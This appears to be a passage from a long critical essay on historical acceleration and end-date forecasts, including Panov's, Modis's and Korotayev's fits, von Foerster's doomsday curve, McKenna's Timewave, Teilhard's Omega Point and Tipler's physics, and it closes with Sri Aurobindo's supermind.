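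### Panov's biospheric revolutions

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, used 19 events, from the origin of life four billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) calls these events biospheric revolutions and treats life and human history as one continuous process. His formula is t_n = t* − T/a^n. Here t_n is the date of the nth event, t* is the end date, and T is the length of the whole period. The time left until t* is divided by a from each event to the next.

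The best fit gave a ratio of 2.67 ± 0.15 and an end date of 2004 ± 15. The last part of his list shows how closely the events follow the rule:

| Milestone | Years before 2004 | Times closer than the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | about 10,500 | 3.8 |
| First states and writing | about 5,500 | 1.9 |
| Empires and the age of Socrates and Buddha | 2,750 | 2.0 |
| Start of the Middle Ages | 1,500 | 1.8 |
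| Printing and the start of the modern period | 500 | 3.0 |
| Steam and the telegraph | 174 | 2.9 |
| Information revolution | 54 | 3.2 |

The ratios vary a good deal, but over four billion years the events stay fairly close to the line. Taken literally, the formula puts further revolutions in about 1984, 1996 and 2001, and infinitely many by 2004. The top of Panov's error range, 2019, has also passed. Panov did not take the formula literally. He called it a description of the data rather than a theory, and unfit for serious prediction of the far future.

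Panov extrapolated the rule backwards. If the chemical evolution that led to life fits the same series, it should have taken five to seven billion years. On Earth it took less than 200 million years. Panov proposed that most of the chemistry had happened on older planets and that its products had travelled here through space. That might be true, but an ordinary reading of the same evidence is that the rule fails at the first point outside the list.

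### Modis's milestones and Kurzweil's chart

Theodore Modis, who criticised Kurzweil's exponentials, had earlier assembled the milestones that Kurzweil used in one of his best-known charts. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), he pooled 302 dates from 13 lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a museum timeline, and a list that a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist supplied on request. Modis wrote the thirteenth list himself, partly because the others mostly neglected the twentieth century. He then reduced the dates to 28 "canonical" milestones.

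To measure complexity, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all the milestones were about equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap after it. Shrinking gaps therefore count as rising complexity by definition. By this measure, the transistor and the structure of DNA added more complexity than the first animals simply because the next milestone came after 45 years instead of hundreds of millions.

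Modis fitted two curves, an exponential and a logistic, or S-curve. On the exponential, the next gaps would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. All the future gaps would add up to about 25 years, so the series would end around 2020. On the logistic, change was fastest around 1990, and the next gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis preferred the logistic because it fitted somewhat better and because common sense counted against the exponential.

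One can check this forecast. In a later paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis reports that the exponential curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic curve puts the next one around 2033. But in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) already includes artificial intelligence among the milestones, and finds that the series fits a logistic process near its peak. If AI's milestone is the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came 14 years later than the exponential curve predicted and 11 years earlier than the logistic curve did.

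Kurzweil's chart plots the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the milestone occurred. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum noticed in 2005 that the line stopped about thirty years short of the present. He extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil answered that extending such a line is invalid, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future. He is right about the scale, but this means the chart can only illustrate past acceleration and cannot date a singularity.

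### Korotayev's fits

Andrey Korotayev, a social scientist at HSE University in Moscow, estimated the end date from the data. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) converted each gap into a rate of milestones per year and fitted the formula y = C/(t* − t)^β to both lists, where t* is the end date. If β is 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola.

| | Modis's list, as Kurzweil used it | Panov's list |
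|---|---|---|
| C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| End date t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 99.89% | 99.91% |

With C close to 2, the formula gives about one milestone per thousand years when the end is two thousand years away, and about one per century when it is two hundred years away. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential although it is hyperbolic. An exponential curve fitted to Modis's list explains only 28% of the variation.

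Korotayev had disliked many of the milestones and their dates, but he came to take them seriously because two people, working separately from different sources, had produced lists that fit nearly the same equation.

The fit to Modis's list also implies further milestones. After the 1995 milestone, for the internet and the human genome, the next should come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as the printing press or the steam engine. The method has no rule for deciding whether developments in AI match every one of these years, as an enthusiast could argue, or whether AI is a single milestone still under way, as a sceptic could.

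### Von Foerster's doomsday

Korotayev's third curve tracks world population instead of milestones. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population spanning nearly two thousand years, and it reached infinity on that date. Its exponent was 0.99, so it too was almost a simple hyperbola.

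Bacteria with unlimited food double at a constant pace. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains that the paper assumed people have an advantage over bacteria because they can think. If more people have more ideas, and those ideas let the land support more people, growth becomes hyperbolic. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling times that the formula implies: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

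The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to prevent the catastrophe by acting as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population.

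The formula nevertheless worked well for a while. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, an updated version of his article, Korotayev (2025) uses a rounded form in which population in billions is 215/(2027 − year).

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.7 billion | about 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.8 billion | 3.7 billion |
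| 2000 | 8.0 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| 2016 | 19.5 billion | about 7.5 billion |
| 2026 | 215 billion | over 8 billion |

The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%. By 13 November 2026, many governments were worried about low birth rates. Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or lack of room. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for this choice.

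### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

Every hyperbola has to break before its end date, and Korotayev thinks this one is already giving way to a slowdown. His main reason is that population followed the same kind of curve towards almost the same date, but left it in the early 1970s, half a century before that date. He also cites studies that find slower growth in science, technology and the world economy in recent decades. So he interprets 2027 or 2029 as a turning point, after which the pace of change declines in the long run.

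The historian Akop Nazaretyan disagreed. His *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017) holds that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated that civilization would reach a crucial branching point near the middle of this century. Korotayev replies that none of them did. The Australian, Graeme Snooks, calculated no end date. Kurzweil never extrapolated the hyperbola, and Panov's result was 2004. Another Russian, Sergey Grinchenko, got 1981 and also read it as the start of a slowdown.

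The analogy with population is good only if population growth is related to the milestones, and Korotayev, building on calculations by Alexey Fomin, argues that it is. During human history, population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. When population grows hyperbolically, each 2.67-fold increase shortens the time left before the end date by the same factor. If each revolution follows such an increase, the gaps between revolutions also shrink by a factor of 2.67, and both series end on the same date. The proposed cause is that a larger population includes more inventors, whose inventions then support more people.

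This is a plausible account of the last ten thousand years, though it cannot explain why the Cambrian explosion falls on the same line. It also gives a reason to expect a slowdown, since fewer births eventually mean fewer inventors. But if AI does the inventing, as in Good's argument, the number of inventors no longer depends on the birth rate, and we can predict little from the history of population.

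### McKenna's Timewave Zero

Terence McKenna, an American writer and lecturer on psychedelic drugs, traced the idea behind his date to a 1971 expedition to the Colombian Amazon, during which he and his brother Dennis took psilocybin mushrooms. They published the idea in *The Invisible Landscape* (1975). McKenna believed that the universe produces ever more "novelty", meaning new and more connected forms, and that novelty rises and falls in a pattern hidden in the *I Ching*, the ancient Chinese book of divination.

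The *I Ching* contains 64 hexagrams, figures of six lines that are each solid or broken. In the traditional order, the first has six solid lines and the second six broken ones, so six lines change. Two lines change between the second and the third, and four between the third and the fourth. McKenna counted the changes through the whole series and graphed them. He set the graph against a reversed copy of itself and combined the result at three different sizes. This gave him 384 numbers, one for each line of the 64 hexagrams. He treated each number as a day, and 384 days are almost exactly 13 lunar months.

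He then multiplied by 64 repeatedly:

| Cycle | Length |
|---|---|
| 384 days | about 1 year |
| × 64 | 67 years |
| × 64² | 4,300 years |
| × 64³ | 276,000 years |
| × 64⁴ | 17.6 million years |
| × 64⁵ | 1.1 billion years |
| × 64⁶ | 72 billion years |

Dividing repeatedly by 64 gives cycles of 6 days, 135 minutes, about 2 minutes and about 2 seconds. The timewave adds the graph to itself at all these scales, with each copy's height scaled in proportion to its length. The curve for the last 67 years therefore has exactly the same shape as the curve for the last 4,300 years, but is 64 times smaller. A low point on the curve means high novelty, and the curve reaches zero at the end date. The cycles shrink by a constant ratio, as Panov's gaps do, so infinitely many of them end together. The longest cycle in the table would have begun more than 50 billion years before the Big Bang.

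The 384 numbers do not determine when the end comes, so McKenna had to choose the date by sliding the curve along history until its dips seemed to match important events. He started a 67-year cycle with the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, which put the end in the middle of November 2012. He later moved the end date about a month, to 21 December, when a major cycle of the Maya calendar ended.

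The British mathematician Matthew Watkins examined the construction in his 1996 essay "Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?". He wrote out McKenna's procedure as a formula and found that it reversed the sign of some of the numbers partway through. Nothing in the *I Ching* or in McKenna's explanation required this step, later known as the "half twist", and McKenna could not justify it. Without the step, the curve has a different shape. Watkins concluded that the timewave does not follow from the order of the hexagrams, as McKenna had claimed it did.

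The physicist John Sheliak tried to repair the construction by giving each change between hexagrams a direction as well as a size. He applied this consistently and obtained a new set of 384 numbers. McKenna accepted the revision, known as Timewave One, and Sheliak argued that it matched history better than the original. The revision answers the complaint about the half twist, but it creates a worse problem. McKenna had spent twenty years finding that the first curve matched history. If a differently shaped curve also matches, this mainly shows how easy it is to find an important event near any dip. The revision left the end date unchanged, because the date had never come from the numbers.

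McKenna died in 2000. Nothing happened on 21 December 2012 that anyone could identify as the end of the series. Peter Meyer, who wrote the software that draws the wave, had argued for a date in July 2018, which has also passed.

### How much the list-maker contributes

Panov, Modis and Korotayev published their events and formulas, so others can repeat their work, and their fits contain nothing like the half twist. But the fits also depend on someone deciding what counts as a major event. Panov acknowledges that there is no exact method for selecting revolutions. For the human part of his list he followed two Russian scholars, Igor Diakonov and Sergei Kapitza, who had both already argued that history was accelerating. Diakonov had also suggested that the acceleration pointed to a singularity in the near future.

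Someone listing events can produce the pattern without noticing. Suppose a woman sums up her life as her birth 60 years ago, her marriage 25 years ago, a new job 8 years ago, a move 3 years ago, a long holiday last year and a trip to the dentist last month. The gap between each event and the next is between 58% and 92% of the earlier event's age. In Panov's formula, each gap is 63% of the time left before the end date. Applied to her list, his method would predict a singularity within weeks.

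*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the general argument. People who want to cover billions of years and still include recent events tend to think in powers of ten. If they spread events evenly over such a scale, each event is a fixed number of times older than the next, so the gap between them is automatically proportional to age. According to the essay, this proportionality accounts for about 70% of the variation in Modis's data, even on a linear scale.

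Almost any list of events looks regular on a chart that plots the gap after each event against the event's age. The gap cannot be longer than the age, and it is much shorter only when two events nearly coincide, and most people would count those as one event. On axes that cover ten powers of ten, a gap of 50% of the age looks nearly the same as a gap of 90%, so Korotayev's R² of 99.9% is much less surprising than it sounds.

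Modis's procedure nearly builds in the straight line. He sorted his 302 dates into intervals that get longer by a constant factor towards the past, and chose the intervals so that each would catch one cluster of events. Peaks found this way will be roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Modis (2024) explains in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that the canonical dates are averages over clusters, which is why some look wrong. For example, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears at 54.6 million years ago instead of 66 million.

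Memory may have the same effect on whole societies. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber finds that the intervals between the most notable events of the last 40,000 years seem to converge to zero within a few decades, and asks whether this is a by-product of how people remember. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggests that history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, which would explain why there have always been prophets of the end. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) gives a hypothetical list from 1906, with the printing press 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70 and the telephone 30. Modis's list has only two milestones for the period from the steam engine to 1906.

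Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium predicts that a chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. One can test something close to this by leaving out Panov's later milestones and fitting his formula to the rest by least squares:

| Last milestone included | Best-fitting end date |
|---|---|
| AD 500 | about 1000 |
| 1500 | about 1720 |
| 1830 | about 1925 |
| 1950 | about 1990 |

The date in the last row is a little earlier than Panov's own result but within a year or so of his error range. Each time the list gets longer, the end date moves to a date not far beyond the newest milestone. With the list that stops at AD 500, an end date of 2000 doubles the squared error, so a sixth-century scholar with this list would have rejected an end date in our century with some confidence. The test shows that the end date is not a stable feature of the series, though it does not show that Panov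 chose his events badly.

### What the defenders reply

The best reply, and the one that convinced Korotayev, is that Modis's and Panov's lists give end dates only two years apart despite having different milestones and sources. Modis's list has 27 milestones in Kurzweil's version, and Panov's has 20, counting one he added for 1991. Only one milestone has more or less the same name and date in both. Korotayev compared the bibliographies and found no source in common. Modis used Western works in English, whereas most of Panov's sources were Russian.

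The sources are less separate than this suggests. Korotayev notes that the English version of Panov's article cites the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis also used, so he chose the Russian version for his fits to avoid the overlap. More importantly, using different sources does not remove a bias that all list-makers share. Both men worked in the early 2000s, wanted to cover billions of years, and ended with the technology of their own time. If people in that position tend to space events evenly on a logarithmic scale, their lists will agree even if they share no sources. A list compiled in 1800, or by someone from a culture with a different idea of what matters, would be a much better check.

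The two-year agreement also depends on the choice of method. Panov's method gave 2004 for his list, while Korotayev's gave 2027 for a slightly different version of it, a difference of 23 years. For Modis's milestones, the exponential fit implies about 2020 and Korotayev's fit 2029, a difference of about nine years. Korotayev says he would not take the matching dates too seriously and attributes them largely to coincidence.

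In 2012 Modis himself suggested, over the protests of the book's editor, that recent milestones might only seem crowded together. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) answers the objection about memory by arguing that people recognised the importance of most milestones at once, including the internet and AI, and in some cases saw it in advance. This shows that recent milestones are not trivial, but people in 1906 also knew at once that the telephone was important, and it still does not have its own place on Modis's list. The lasting importance of the six most recent milestones is the hardest to judge, and Modis says his fits depend heavily on them.

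Von Foerster's curve is the strongest evidence of real acceleration, because nobody selects which people to count. Estimates for ancient populations are rough, but the rise in the growth rate up to the 1960s is far too large to be an error. Human history therefore sped up in at least one measurable way for thousands of years, roughly along a hyperbola. The trend broke about fifty years before the end date that the curve predicted.

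The remaining dates, 2027 and 2029, fall in the years when several forecasters expect AI to take over AI research. If AI does transform history by then, that would be little evidence for the curves, though people will probably credit them, because their dates tend to fall soon after the latest milestone and Korotayev, who calculated both dates, expects the pace of change to slow. Díez Faixat fits a different pattern to the history of the universe and puts the end almost two centuries later, in 2217.

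## Teilhard de Chardin's Omega Point and Frank Tipler's physical version

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, expected human evolution to end with all minds united around God, at what he called the Omega Point. He gave no date, and thought it might take several million years. In the 1980s the American physicist Frank Tipler reused the name for a theory in which the universe collapses to a final singularity, in the literal, physical sense, and intelligent life uses the collapse to compute without limit.

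Teilhard wrote his main book in Peking between 1938 and 1940, some years after he helped discover the fossils of Peking Man. His Jesuit superiors forbade him to publish it, and it came out only in 1955, the year he died.

### Complexity and the noosphere

In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), Teilhard begins by observing that atoms combine into molecules, molecules into cells, and cells into animals with brains. Animals with more elaborate nervous systems seem to have richer minds. He concludes that complexity and consciousness rise together. He defines complexity as the number of parts a thing has and the number and variety of links between them, so even a large heap of sand is not complex.

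He also applied the law to the simplest matter. He thought nothing in evolution is wholly new, so he concluded that even a molecule must have a trace of inner life, too faint to detect. To explain the upward trend, he divided energy into tangential energy, which physicists measure, and radial energy, which nobody has measured. He thought radial energy draws matter towards greater complexity and consciousness.

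Teilhard thought consciousness could also change abruptly, as water does when it boils. For him, the great change came when our ancestors began to reflect, meaning that they not only knew things, as animals do, but also knew that they knew them.

Reflection reversed the usual direction of evolution. Most successful groups of animals split into many species. The biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the English edition, gives the example of birds, which have about 8,500. People also spread over the world, but they kept interbreeding and exchanging ideas, so they remained one species. Because the earth is round, people who keep moving apart eventually meet again, and as their numbers grow, they have to deal with one another more. Teilhard called the resulting layer of thought around the planet the *noosphere*, from the Greek word for mind.

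In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, a 1947 essay that became a chapter of *The Future of Man*, Teilhard compared the noosphere to a body. Its heredity consists of schools, libraries and traditions, which pass on far more than genes could. Its machines depend on one another so closely that they are becoming one network. Its brain consists of people thinking together, connected by radio and television. He welcomed the first electronic computers, which handled hundreds of thousands of signals a second, because they would relieve people of tedious work and speed up research.

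Teilhard even thought unemployment was a good sign. Machines were freeing people from manual labour, who could then turn to research, which he expected to become humanity's main activity. He called forcing them back into factories "a biological absurdity". His argument depends on people doing the research. AI now does a growing share of it, so his reason for welcoming unemployment is weaker than it was in 1947.

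### Why there has to be a centre

Up to this point the theory is a hopeful theory of society and does not require a God. Teilhard brought one in because he saw that crowding people together does not unite them. Communism and Nazism had organised millions, and had produced "the crystal instead of the cell". He thought that only love could unite people without turning them into parts of a machine, because it joins them by what is deepest in them. By love he meant any attraction of one being to another, which he believed existed in a rudimentary form even between molecules. But he argued that people cannot love an anonymous mass, so they can love humanity as a whole only if there is something personal at its centre.

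Teilhard gave two reasons why this centre, Omega, must exist already. First, people cannot love something that will exist only in the remote future. Second, if Omega were merely a product of evolution on earth, it would perish with the earth, and people who knew that all their work would come to nothing would stop working. He concluded that Omega must be independent of evolution and beyond time and space.

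Both reasons depend on the assumption that if people need something, it exists. A ship's crew may lose heart unless there is land nearby, but this is not evidence that there is land nearby. It is also doubtful that people have this need, since many work hard for grandchildren who are not yet born, or for causes they do not expect to last for ever.

Teilhard insisted that individuals survive the union rather than dissolve in it like a drop in the ocean. He held that "union differentiates", as when cells in a body take on distinct roles or lovers feel most themselves when lost in each other. At Omega, each person would therefore be more distinct than before and still conscious of being that person. Preserving people's discoveries and works of art would not be enough, since he called these only a shadow of the people themselves. He believed that human souls already escape to Omega at death,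 one by one, whereas an animal's inner life falls back into matter.

Teilhard's example of lovers supports him better than his example of cells. A nerve cell becomes distinctive by giving up the ability to live on its own, and as far as anyone knows, it gains no experience in return. A society could likewise make its members more specialised while making each of them less of a person.

### The end of the world, and Christ

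The end comes when the noosphere is so concentrated that humanity as a whole reflects on itself, as individuals once began to do. Mind then detaches from the planet and rests on what Teilhard called "God-Omega". Sri Aurobindo, by contrast, expected a higher consciousness to transform life on earth. Teilhard considered that people might spread to other planets or contact other noospheres, but thought both too unlikely to dwell on.

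Teilhard left open whether the end would be peaceful. In the version he hoped for, science has conquered disease and hunger, and hatred has disappeared. In the other, which he thought closer to traditional Christian teaching, evil grows along with good, the noosphere splits, and only those who accept Omega pass over to it.

Teilhard accepted that a comet or a plague could in theory destroy humanity, but he had "higher reasons" for being certain that it would survive to reach the Omega Point. He thought that only human beings could carry evolution to its end, and that a universe that let them fail would be absurd. But the universe may well be absurd in this sense. Vinge took the risk of extinction seriously enough to want settlements beyond the earth.

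*The Cosmo-Mystic* explains that Teilhard identified the Omega of evolution with the Christ of revelation. He believed that God became part of the material world in Christ and leads evolution towards unity from there. He also used Christianity as evidence for Omega, reasoning that if Omega is already at work, there should be some trace of it. He found one in the love that Christians have felt for God and for strangers over twenty centuries. Yet he admitted that he would probably never have thought of Omega if he had not already been a believer. Since he had used the religion as his model, the match between it and his theory is much less surprising.

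### Medawar's attack and the replies

The harshest scientific criticism came from Peter Medawar, a British biologist who had just won a Nobel Prize. In a 1961 review in the journal *Mind*, which shared the book's title, *The Phenomenon of Man*, he called most of the book nonsense. He wrote that Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because he had first taken great pains to deceive himself.

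Much of the review criticizes Teilhard's use of words. He asked people to read the book as a scientific treatise, but he used "energy", "force" and "dimension" as metaphors while treating them as if they kept their scientific meanings. He describes consciousness sometimes as a form of energy, sometimes as a dimension, and sometimes as a substance made of particles.

Medawar also denied that evolution has a main direction. Some lines of animals have developed larger brains, but plants have none, and Teilhard passed over them because they have no nervous system in which to trace the growth of mind. Anyone can find a trend in evolution by choosing the branches that show it, just as a botanist could choose flowering plants and conclude that evolution leads toward flowers.

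Medawar accepted that something had increased, since a human egg contains richer and more complicated genetic instructions than a bacterium, and he suggested that radial energy might be the same thing as information content. But more information does not mean more consciousness. He also thought Teilhard was confused about the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder increases in a closed system. Living things can become more orderly without a special force to overcome the law, because they take in energy and create more disorder elsewhere.

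If evolution has no main direction and complexity is not the same as consciousness, there is no trend to extrapolate to a supreme consciousness. Medawar's sarcasm has probably made it easier for Teilhard's admirers to dismiss the review, but I have found nothing in the replies that justifies the extrapolation.

Teilhard's defenders have mostly kept his idea of the noosphere and changed the rest. Huxley suggested that complexity is a condition for mind, not its cause, and could not accept Teilhard's reconciliation of Christianity's supernatural elements with evolution. According to *the phenomenon of man wikipedia* (2019), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson found the book "scientifically prophetic in many ways" and thought the Omega Point, as Teilhard meant it, was achievable in the foreseeable future. Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard’s Formation of the Noosphere*, goes through Teilhard's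 whole 1947 essay and updates it with current science.

In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart (2008) offers the most thorough repair of Teilhard's law. He replaces consciousness with computation, and measures an object's complexity by the computing work needed to simulate it. Under the revised law, more complex systems and more powerful computers emerge together. This version avoids the claim that molecules have minds, and researchers could at least try to test it. But Teilhard's case for Omega depends on persons and love, and a universe can contain more and more computation without having a person at its centre.

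Huxley, who did not believe in God, and many Catholics both admired the book. Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023) quotes a review by Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, who objected that the text was so ambiguous that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm. He thought the book pointed to important problems and left them unsolved.

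### The Church's warning

The Catholic Church also objected to the ambiguity. In June 1962 the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, warned that Teilhard's works contained ambiguities and serious errors that offended Catholic teaching. It urged bishops and the heads of seminaries and universities to protect students from the works' dangers, but did not ban the books. In 1981 the Vatican said the warning still stood.

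Popes have nevertheless praised him. In 2009 Benedict XVI spoke of Teilhard's great vision of "a true cosmic liturgy, where the cosmos becomes a living host" (quoted in *the phenomenon of man wikipedia*), and Francis cited him in the encyclical *Laudato si'* in 2015. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, the Catholic writer Ilia Delio (2026) uses his ideas to criticise Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. She argues that it gives too small an answer to the question of what it means to be human, because it asks people only to remain what they are.

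### Tipler's collapsing universe

Tipler developed his theory with the cosmologist John Barrow in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) and then alone in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). They started from the postulate that intelligence, once it exists in the universe, never dies out. Tipler argued that this could be true even if the universe ends in a big crunch, a collapse to infinite density after a finite time. He measured a mind's life in thoughts rather than years, and a mind that thinks faster and faster could have infinitely many thoughts before the end.

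That depends on how quickly the mind's speed rises. Suppose one second remains, and one unit of computation is what the mind could do in a second at its present speed. The table compares a speed inversely proportional to the time left with one inversely proportional to the square root of that time.

| Seconds left | Units done if speed = 1/time left | Units done if speed = 1/√(time left) |
|---|---|---|
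| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 10^-43 | 99 | 2.00 |
| 0 | no limit | 2 |

Both speeds become infinite at the end, but only the faster rise gives unlimited computation. With the faster rise, each halving of the remaining time adds the same amount of computation, about 0.7 units, and there are infinitely many halvings.

Such a rise depends on several conditions in Tipler's account. The universe has to be finite in size and has to collapse, and life has to spread through it before the late stages of the collapse. The computers need energy, which Tipler proposed to take from an uneven collapse. If space shrinks faster in one direction than in others, radiation becomes hotter in that direction, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. Light must also be able to cross the universe an unlimited number of times, so that all its parts stay in contact. To make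 this possible, life has to keep changing the direction in which space shrinks fastest. Finally, memory has to grow without limit and survive any temperature.

If all this happens, every part of the universe can communicate with every other right up to the end, and history finishes at a single point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point. As Steinhart explains, Tipler thought the soul was the program that runs a human body, and expected the computers of the far future to bring back the dead by running exact simulations of them and their worlds. These people could then live indefinitely and improve.

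The computers would not need records of the dead, because they could simulate every possible person. A million-bit description of a person allows 2^1,000,000 different people. A realistic description would need far more bits, but the number of possible people would still be finite, so an unlimited computation could simulate them all. This method would also produce people who never lived, including some who remember your life with a different childhood, and nothing in the simulation would mark which of them is you. Even a perfect copy raises Kurzweil's question of whether it is the same person or somebody new.

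### The objections, and the discovery of 1998

The cosmologist George Ellis, who had written a standard book on space and time with Stephen Hawking, reviewed *The Physics of Immortality* for *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". He thought Tipler's imagination was unconstrained by the normal discipline of science and philosophy. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch took the physics of the Omega Point seriously but rejected Tipler's identification of it with God.

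The postulate behind the theory has little support. According to Steinhart, Tipler argued that it is beautiful and that beautiful postulates are more likely to be true. Steinhart considers this argument very weak. Another problem appears in the last row of the table, where about 10^-43 seconds remain. Physicists expect general relativity to fail at that point, and they have no established theory to replace it. The mind has done 99 units of computation by then. The rest of the infinite total must come afterwards, when nobody knows whether time can still be halved.

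In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. A universe whose expansion keeps speeding up does not collapse, and Steinhart concludes that the evidence appears to refute the theory. The refutation is not quite final, because nobody knows what causes the acceleration or whether it will last.

Tipler replied that life will stop the acceleration of the universe's expansion. In *The Physics of Christianity* (2007) he proposed that future civilizations will convert ordinary matter into energy by a process that particle theory allows but nobody has observed. As they use up the matter, a field filling space will settle into a lower state, the acceleration will end, and the universe will collapse after all. He argued that this has to happen because black holes in a universe that lasted forever would evaporate and destroy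 information, violating quantum mechanics.

Many physicists now think that the information escapes as a black hole evaporates, in which case a collapse is not necessary. The reply also requires life to change the state of space in regions it can never visit. While the acceleration continues, it carries most of the galaxies we can see out of reach, even for a traveller at nearly the speed of light.

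### Teilhard and the technological singularity

Steinhart fits Teilhard's history of the universe into Kurzweil's six epochs. The two accounts agree fairly well until people merge with their technology, which is where Kurzweil puts the singularity. For Teilhard that merger only completes the noosphere, and the decisive event comes much later, when mind leaves matter. In Kurzweil's sixth epoch intelligence spreads through matter across the universe, which Teilhard thought was the wrong direction. Steinhart brings the two accounts closer by suggesting that people could leave matter and still run as programs on a deeper, computational level of physics. This is his own speculation, and nobody has found such a level.

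Steinhart also says that Teilhard was almost surely the first to discuss accelerating technology that leads to superintelligence. His best evidence is a passage in the 1947 essay about machines "accelerating and multiplying their own growth", which he reads as describing a global machine that directs its own evolution. On that reading, Teilhard anticipated Good's intelligence explosion by almost twenty years. But in the next sentence Teilhard identifies the inventive core of the whole apparatus with the thinking centre of the noosphere, which he describes as people thinking together. The machines speed up one another's development because people use them to invent more, whereas Good's argument depends on machines that do the inventing themselves.

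Other scholars doubt that Teilhard belongs with the transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biology. P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism* quotes Delio's reply to Steinhart that Teilhard wanted to deepen the biological process of life rather than transcend its limits through technology. Lambert (2020), in *Teilhard de Chardin et le « transhumain »*, finds a contradiction in Teilhard's view of human evolution, but thinks that Teilhard's emphasis on charity and the human person could correct some of transhumanism's dangers. Steinhart's reading does have some basis, because Teilhard hoped that people would take control of their own heredity, and in *The Phenomenon of Man* he called for "a nobly human form of eugenics".

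Teilhard's influence on Tipler is clear from the name Omega Point. According to Steinhart, the roboticist Hans Moravec and other transhumanists then took ideas from Barrow and Tipler, often without knowing their origin. The evidence of Teilhard's influence on Kurzweil is weaker. Steinhart's abstract lists Kurzweil among those who took up Teilhard's work, but the article shows only that their ideas are similar, which could be because both men extended the same history of evolution into the future. Steinhart does not connect Vinge with Teilhard, and in 1993 Vinge traced the idea of the singularity to Good and to Ulam's conversation with von Neumann.

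## Sri Aurobindo's supermind and Ken Wilber's integral theory

The Indian yogi Aurobindo Ghose (1872–1950), known as Sri Aurobindo, expected evolution to produce a higher kind of consciousness, which he called supermind, and a human body suited to it. He wanted life on earth to change, unlike Teilhard, whose Omega Point takes mind away from the planet. The American writer Ken Wilber later put supermind at the top of his scale of human development, and some of his followers use that scale to argue that technology alone cannot bring about a real singularity.

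Masi (2023), in *The Integral Cosmology of Sri Aurobindo*, tells how Aurobindo's father sent him to England at seven to keep him away from Indian mysticism. He returned to India 14 years later, joined the revolutionary movement against British rule, and spent about a year in jail after his arrest in 1908. His spiritual experiences there became the basis of his later work. In 1910 he left politics for Pondicherry in the south, where he stayed for the rest of his life.

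### Spirit hidden in matter

Aurobindo (1939) begins *The Life Divine*, first published in instalments from 1914 to 1919, by objecting that the theory of evolution says life appeared in matter and mind in living things but doesn't explain why. His answer, which comes from Vedanta, the Hindu philosophy based on the Upanishads, is that life could emerge from matter because it was already hidden there, as mind was hidden in life. He calls this hiding *involution*, and evolution is the reverse process, in which what was hidden emerges. If something higher is in turn hidden in mind, at least one more stage is still to come.

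Aurobindo placed life, mind and supermind as steps between matter and pure spirit. He thought that without such steps, matter and spirit seem so different that people end up denying one of them. European materialists denied spirit, and Indian ascetics turned their backs on the world. Each side had gained in its own way, but he thought India had suffered a "bankruptcy of Life" and Europe was heading for an equal bankruptcy of the spirit. He preferred a line he took from the Upanishads, "Matter also is Brahman", where Brahman means the ultimate reality.

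Supermind, as Aurobindo described it, would possess the truth directly, whereas mind has to search for it and put it together from partial views. He expected such direct knowledge to bring a "practical omnipotence". Just below supermind is the *overmind*, where, according to a book review in the Indian magazine Open, the first traces of ignorance appear because things begin to look different and separate.

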